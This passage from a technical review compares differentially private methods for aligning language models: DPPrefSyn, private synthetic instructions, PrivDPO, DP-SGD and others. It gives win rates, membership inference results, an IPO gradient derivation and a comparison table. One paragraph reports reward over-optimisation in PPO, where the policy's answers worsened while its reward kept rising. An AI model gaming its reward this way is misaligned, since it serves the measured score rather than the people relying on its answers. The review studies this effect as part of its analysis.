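With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the generator, DPPrefSyn did worse than private training on real pairs for both Qwen-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Gao and Yang nevertheless describe higher win rates "across different downstream LLMs" in their caption for these results. Removing the privacy noise raised DPPrefSyn's win rate for Llama-3-8B only to 44.10%, compared with 59.13% for real pairs without privacy, so the noise isn't the cause. The Qwen generator gave much better results with the same public prompts.

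The Llama-3-8B results contain the best evidence that DPPrefSyn can tolerate noise better than DP-SGD. With the Qwen generator, privacy at ε = 4 lowered DPPrefSyn's win rate by 1.3 points, while DP-SGD on real pairs lost 13.3 points. But DPPrefSyn's smaller drop could also occur if the policy learned mostly from the generator, because noise in the private reward models would then have little effect on it.

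Some of the published pairs suggest that those reward models have a limited ability to identify better responses. When the question is why 4/16 equals 1/4, the preferred response wrongly states that "the numerator (4) is equal to 1/4", while the rejected one stops before giving a reason. In all five OpenAssistant examples in the appendix, the preferred response is the longer one. Five examples are too few to establish a bias towards length, but the reported win rates don't correct for length.

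Gao and Yang also tested privacy with Feng and colleagues' membership inference attack. Against models trained with DP-SGD on real pairs at ε = 4, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.62 to 0.70. Against DPPrefSyn it was about 0.51, close to random guessing. However, it was equally low when DPPrefSyn used no privacy noise, because the attack detects traces of private texts and the policy never trained on any. The result therefore doesn't show whether the noise hides individual preferences or whether the exact group sizes leak information.

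### Private instructions without private preferences

DPPrefSyn relies on public prompts, which may differ from what an organisation's users ask. Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, synthesise only the prompts and leave the responses and preferences to others. They want to protect users before training begins, because companies show real instructions to annotators. DP-SGD limits what a trained model reveals but doesn't stop an annotator from reading a user's medical question. Yu and colleagues found at least a thousand sensitive passages in about 12,000 public instructions from Chatbot Arena, even though the publishers had tried to remove personal information.

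The method first fine-tunes LLaMA 13B on 180,000 real instructions with a variant of DP-SGD and samples a million artificial instructions from the fine-tuned model. It then sorts the artificial instructions into 1,000 clusters and counts how many real ones lie nearest to each cluster's centre. Finally, it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every count and selects artificial instructions from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count.

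This is the same kind of histogram as in DPPrefSyn, but here the proof includes its privacy loss. The histogram raised the total ε only from 5.94 to 5.98. A typical cluster received 180 real instructions, so noise of this size left the overall pattern intact. More clusters would describe the real instructions in finer detail, but each would receive fewer of them, so the noise would be larger relative to each count.

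For supervised fine-tuning, Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer the instructions, then trained LLaMA 7B on the answers. They used GPT-4 to compare the resulting model with one trained on public instructions from older language tasks.

| Training data | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real instructions | no privacy | 68.9% |
| Real instructions and answers, trained with noise | 5.94 | 60.7% |
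| Synthetic instructions, before selection | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic instructions, after selection | 5.98 | 67.8% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that noisy training on real data did worse because it had to protect the answers as well as the instructions, and answers are typically much longer. With synthetic instructions, the noise has to protect only the original instructions, and the later training needs no noise.

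They also ran PPO on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, using a ready-made reward model trained on public preferences. Rewards and win rates followed nearly the same course with private synthetic instructions as with real ones. In both cases, the policy's answers got worse late in training while its reward kept rising, so using private synthetic instructions did not prevent reward over-optimisation.

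PPO can use synthetic instructions directly because its second stage needs only prompts and a reward model. DPO also needs two responses to each instruction and someone to choose between them. Yu and colleagues didn't test DPO with synthetic instructions, but their method doesn't rule it out. The annotators' choices would reveal something about them, so the labels would need privacy protection too. A developer could combine the two protections by showing annotators synthetic instructions and then randomising their labels.

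DPO can also help generate private synthetic data. Jiang and colleagues describe how Hou and colleagues used DPO in a private data generator for federated learning, where the original data stays on users' devices.

### What each privacy method needs

Researchers usually present a privacy method together with one alignment method, but the mathematics often requires much less. PrivDPO, for instance, also works for a reward model, and a short calculation extends it to IPO, DPO's squared-loss relative. IPO minimises

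( h − 1/(2β) )²

where h is the log ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. With β at 0.1, the number in front of the gradient direction v is 2(h − 5) for one label and 2(h + 5) for the other. These always differ by 20, whereas in DPO the two numbers differ by 1. Multiplying PrivDPO's added term by 20 therefore gives an unbiased private update for IPO, with correspondingly more noise.

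Private reward learning is more demanding because it needs a reward model, but it doesn't need PPO. Cho and Sun chose best-of-N sampling, but a developer could also use the private reward model to rank pairs of responses to public prompts and then run DPO on the ranked pairs. DPPrefSyn does almost exactly this with five reward models, so protecting the data and protecting the reward model are closely related.

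A developer can also use the implicit reward of a privately trained DPO policy to label new responses for a second policy or to supply scores for PPO. This causes no further privacy loss if the reference policy and the new prompts are public, but if the first policy was trained with heavy noise, its mistakes will carry over into the labels and scores.

Private PPO and DP-GRPO are tied more closely to their alignment methods, because both protect prompts that the policy responds to during training. In private DPO, the policy doesn't generate responses during training.

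In the table, "nothing in particular" means that a developer can use the method's protection or output with DPO, PPO or another alignment method. The last column shows what researchers presented or tested.

| Method | What it protects | Where the noise enters | What the mathematics needs | Presented or tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response with an unbiased loss | Label | Labels, before training | A loss for a label and for its reverse | DPO; reward model and PPO |
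| PrivDPO | Label | Multiplier on each pair's loss | A loss on the difference between two scores | DPO only |
| SquareχPO | Label | Labels, before training | Its own policy loss, or a preference model in the second version | A variant of DPO |
| Private reward estimation | Label | Reward estimation | Rewards that are linear in known features | Theory of RLHF |
| PROPS | Label | Labels and teachers' votes | Nothing in particular, since it can supply labels | Training in several stages |
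| AUP-RLHF | All labels from one person | During or before reward learning | A reward model | PPO-style RLHF |
| DP-SGD and DP-AdamW | Record | Gradients | Nothing in particular, beyond training by gradients | DPO and PPO |
| Private PPO | Record | Gradients in all three stages | A policy that learns from scored samples | PPO |
| DP-GRPO | Prompt | One combined gradient per prompt | Several scored answers per prompt | GRPO |
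| Private reward learning | Record | Reward model's gradients | Any reward model; a linear one for the guarantee | Best-of-N sampling |
| DPPrefSyn | Record, if the group sizes also receive noise | Dimension reduction, clustering and reward models | Linear reward models to create the pairs; nothing in particular to use them | DPO and PPO |
| Private synthetic instructions | Prompt | Generator's gradients and cluster counts | Nothing in particular | Supervised fine-tuning and PPO |
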